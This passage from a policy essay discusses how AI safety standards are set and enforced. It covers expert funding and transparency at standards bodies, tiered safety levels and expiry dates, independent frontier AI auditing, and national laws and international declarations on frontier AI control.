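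The three models can be combined. A small group might write the tests while SC 42 agrees on the vocabulary and on who may run the tests. Thresholds are the hardest to assign because setting them takes both technical expertise and broad consent, and no model is strong in both.

### Funded experts, declared interests and published minutes

If only a handful of people write most of a standard, a few full-time experts could make a large difference. Paying for three public-interest experts on each of JTC 21's six most delayed standards, on top of existing EU grants, would cost the EU €1.8 million a year at €100,000 per expert.

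Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, better training, and formal credit for academics who contribute. They also point to NIST's "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST develops with a wide range of people before a standards body takes over. Zero drafts give outsiders a say early, when changes are easiest to make. Some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that they would still lack real influence without full participation.

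Funded experts may hesitate to criticise the government that pays them, and they would have no vote at the international or European level. Longer grants would let the same person stay from the proposal to the final vote, which would reduce the delays that newcomers cause.

If experts declared their employers and clients in a simple register, it would help convenors notice when support from several countries comes from one company. The register would avoid the Commission's objection to stricter conflict-of-interest rules, because company experts could still take part. But it would not change what those experts propose, and a company could still work through an association whose members all want the same thing.

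Published minutes would let outsiders see who asked for a requirement to be removed and what reason they gave. Participants might respond by negotiating in private calls and using meetings only to confirm the result. CEN and CENELEC could instead publish each major change to a draft with its technical justification, without naming the person who proposed it. Critics could then challenge the justification while there was still time to restore a removed requirement, but the standards bodies would have to give up some control over text they hope to sell.

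The October proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. It would also introduce transparency and accountability requirements. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) also called for more openness. But SMEunited, an association of small businesses, argues in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal risks reducing small firms' role to supporting EU legislation.

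### Levels, expiry dates and room for stricter laws

A committee could define several measurable levels and let legislators decide which level each model needs. For example, outside experts might spend 50 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards at level 1, 200 hours at level 2 and 1,000 hours at level 3. Engineers would decide how to run the tests. IEC 61508, the standard on the safety of electronic systems, already links its levels to risk.

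A standard that defines several levels of safety requirements would give companies less reason to fight over the text, since agreeing to define level 3 would not commit them to meeting it. They could still try to weaken the requirements for the highest level. Numerical requirements, such as hours of testing, can also give false confidence, because 1,000 hours of poor testing may find fewer problems than 50 hours of good testing.

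An expiry date would prevent a committee from keeping an outdated standard by doing nothing. ISO's new stability dates are weaker because a committee can repeatedly confirm the same text. With an expiry date, a standard on dangerous capabilities might lapse after two years unless countries approved a new edition.

Expiry dates are safest when a law sets duties that continue after the standard lapses. In the EU, a company would lose the presumption of conformity and have to show that its own methods meet the law, so it would have a reason to accept a stricter edition. Where no law applies, the requirement would disappear. In the earlier example of forty countries, ten oppose a standard with a strictness of 11, and one more negative vote at renewal would end it.

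A standard could also state that its requirements are a minimum and that governments may demand more. This clause would not make any government pass a stricter law, but a country that had one could cite the clause if a trading partner accused it of ignoring an international standard. Companies would dislike the clause because they want one set of rules for every market. Different national rules would raise their costs, and a small developer might have to repeat similar tests for several regulators.

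### Auditing as a check on the standard

An audit against a weak standard shows only that the company has met weak requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, in which independent auditors with access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its practices. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and compare its conduct with regulations, industry best practice and its own policies.

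Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, auditors need more access to private information and a fuller look at the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

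Because models change quickly, each finding under the proposal would list the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically if, for example, the developer replaced the model or removed a safeguard. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate generally lasts three years. The proposal would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming those the company had selected.

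An audit could test the standard itself as well as the developer's compliance with it. Suppose outside experts defeat a model's safeguards in 40 of 100 attempts before the developer adopts a standard, and in 38 of 100 afterwards. The developer complies, but the standard has done almost nothing to strengthen the safeguards. A fall to 10 would be much better evidence that the standard works, especially if auditors found similar falls at several companies and used attacks the developers had not seen in advance. Regulators could require such comparisons before a standard came up for renewal.

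Auditors may be reluctant to report that a standard is useless if their income depends on certifying companies against it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Otherwise, they warn, auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI, so they could benefit from more auditing.

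They also recommend an independent body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. SAFA would also accredit auditors, but in its reported form it would not need government approval for its standards.

### Putting the main limits in law or a treaty

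A legislature can adopt a safety limit without companies' agreement. It also has a better claim than a technical committee to decide how much risk the public should bear. For frontier AI, a law could require developers to test for specific dangers, use an outside evaluator, report serious incidents by a fixed deadline and withhold any model that exceeds a defined limit. Standards bodies could then work out how to record the tests and compare the results.

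The cigarette case shows why the law must cover the test as well as the limit. An AI law could let the regulator switch to a better test when one becomes available. That power would make the rules less predictable for developers, and a regulator under political pressure could use it to choose an easier test.

Legislatures can also set weak limits or postpone them, as the EU postponed its high-risk rules. If limits differed between countries, companies would find it harder to sell one model everywhere, and a developer might release a model first in the country with the loosest rules. These problems are the main argument for an international agreement.

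In September 2026, a group of governments called for steps in that direction. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day there were 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

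The call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

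None of this is binding. The United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, had not signed the call when the Dutch government published it, and neither had the UK, France, Japan or India. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed the call but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

A treaty could create binding obligations, but countries would still have to agree to it. ISO can adopt a standard over the objections of several countries because they remain free to ignore it. A country that dislikes a treaty can refuse to join, and if that country is the United States or China, the limits will not bind some of the most important developers. Negotiators may therefore weaken the text to bring them in. A smaller group of countries could agree on stricter limits and bar models that exceed them from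 their markets, but they would risk a trade dispute and the loss of useful models.

France joined a related declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six countries, four civil society signatories and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Google and Meta are not listed. The signatories promise common technical standards and evaluation methods that keep pace with the technology. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare developers.

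The Paris declaration gives public authorities more control than SAFA's reported plans do. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. But the standards can be either "established or recognized" by those authorities, so a government could meet this commitment by writing demanding rules or by approving a document the companies wrote for themselves.
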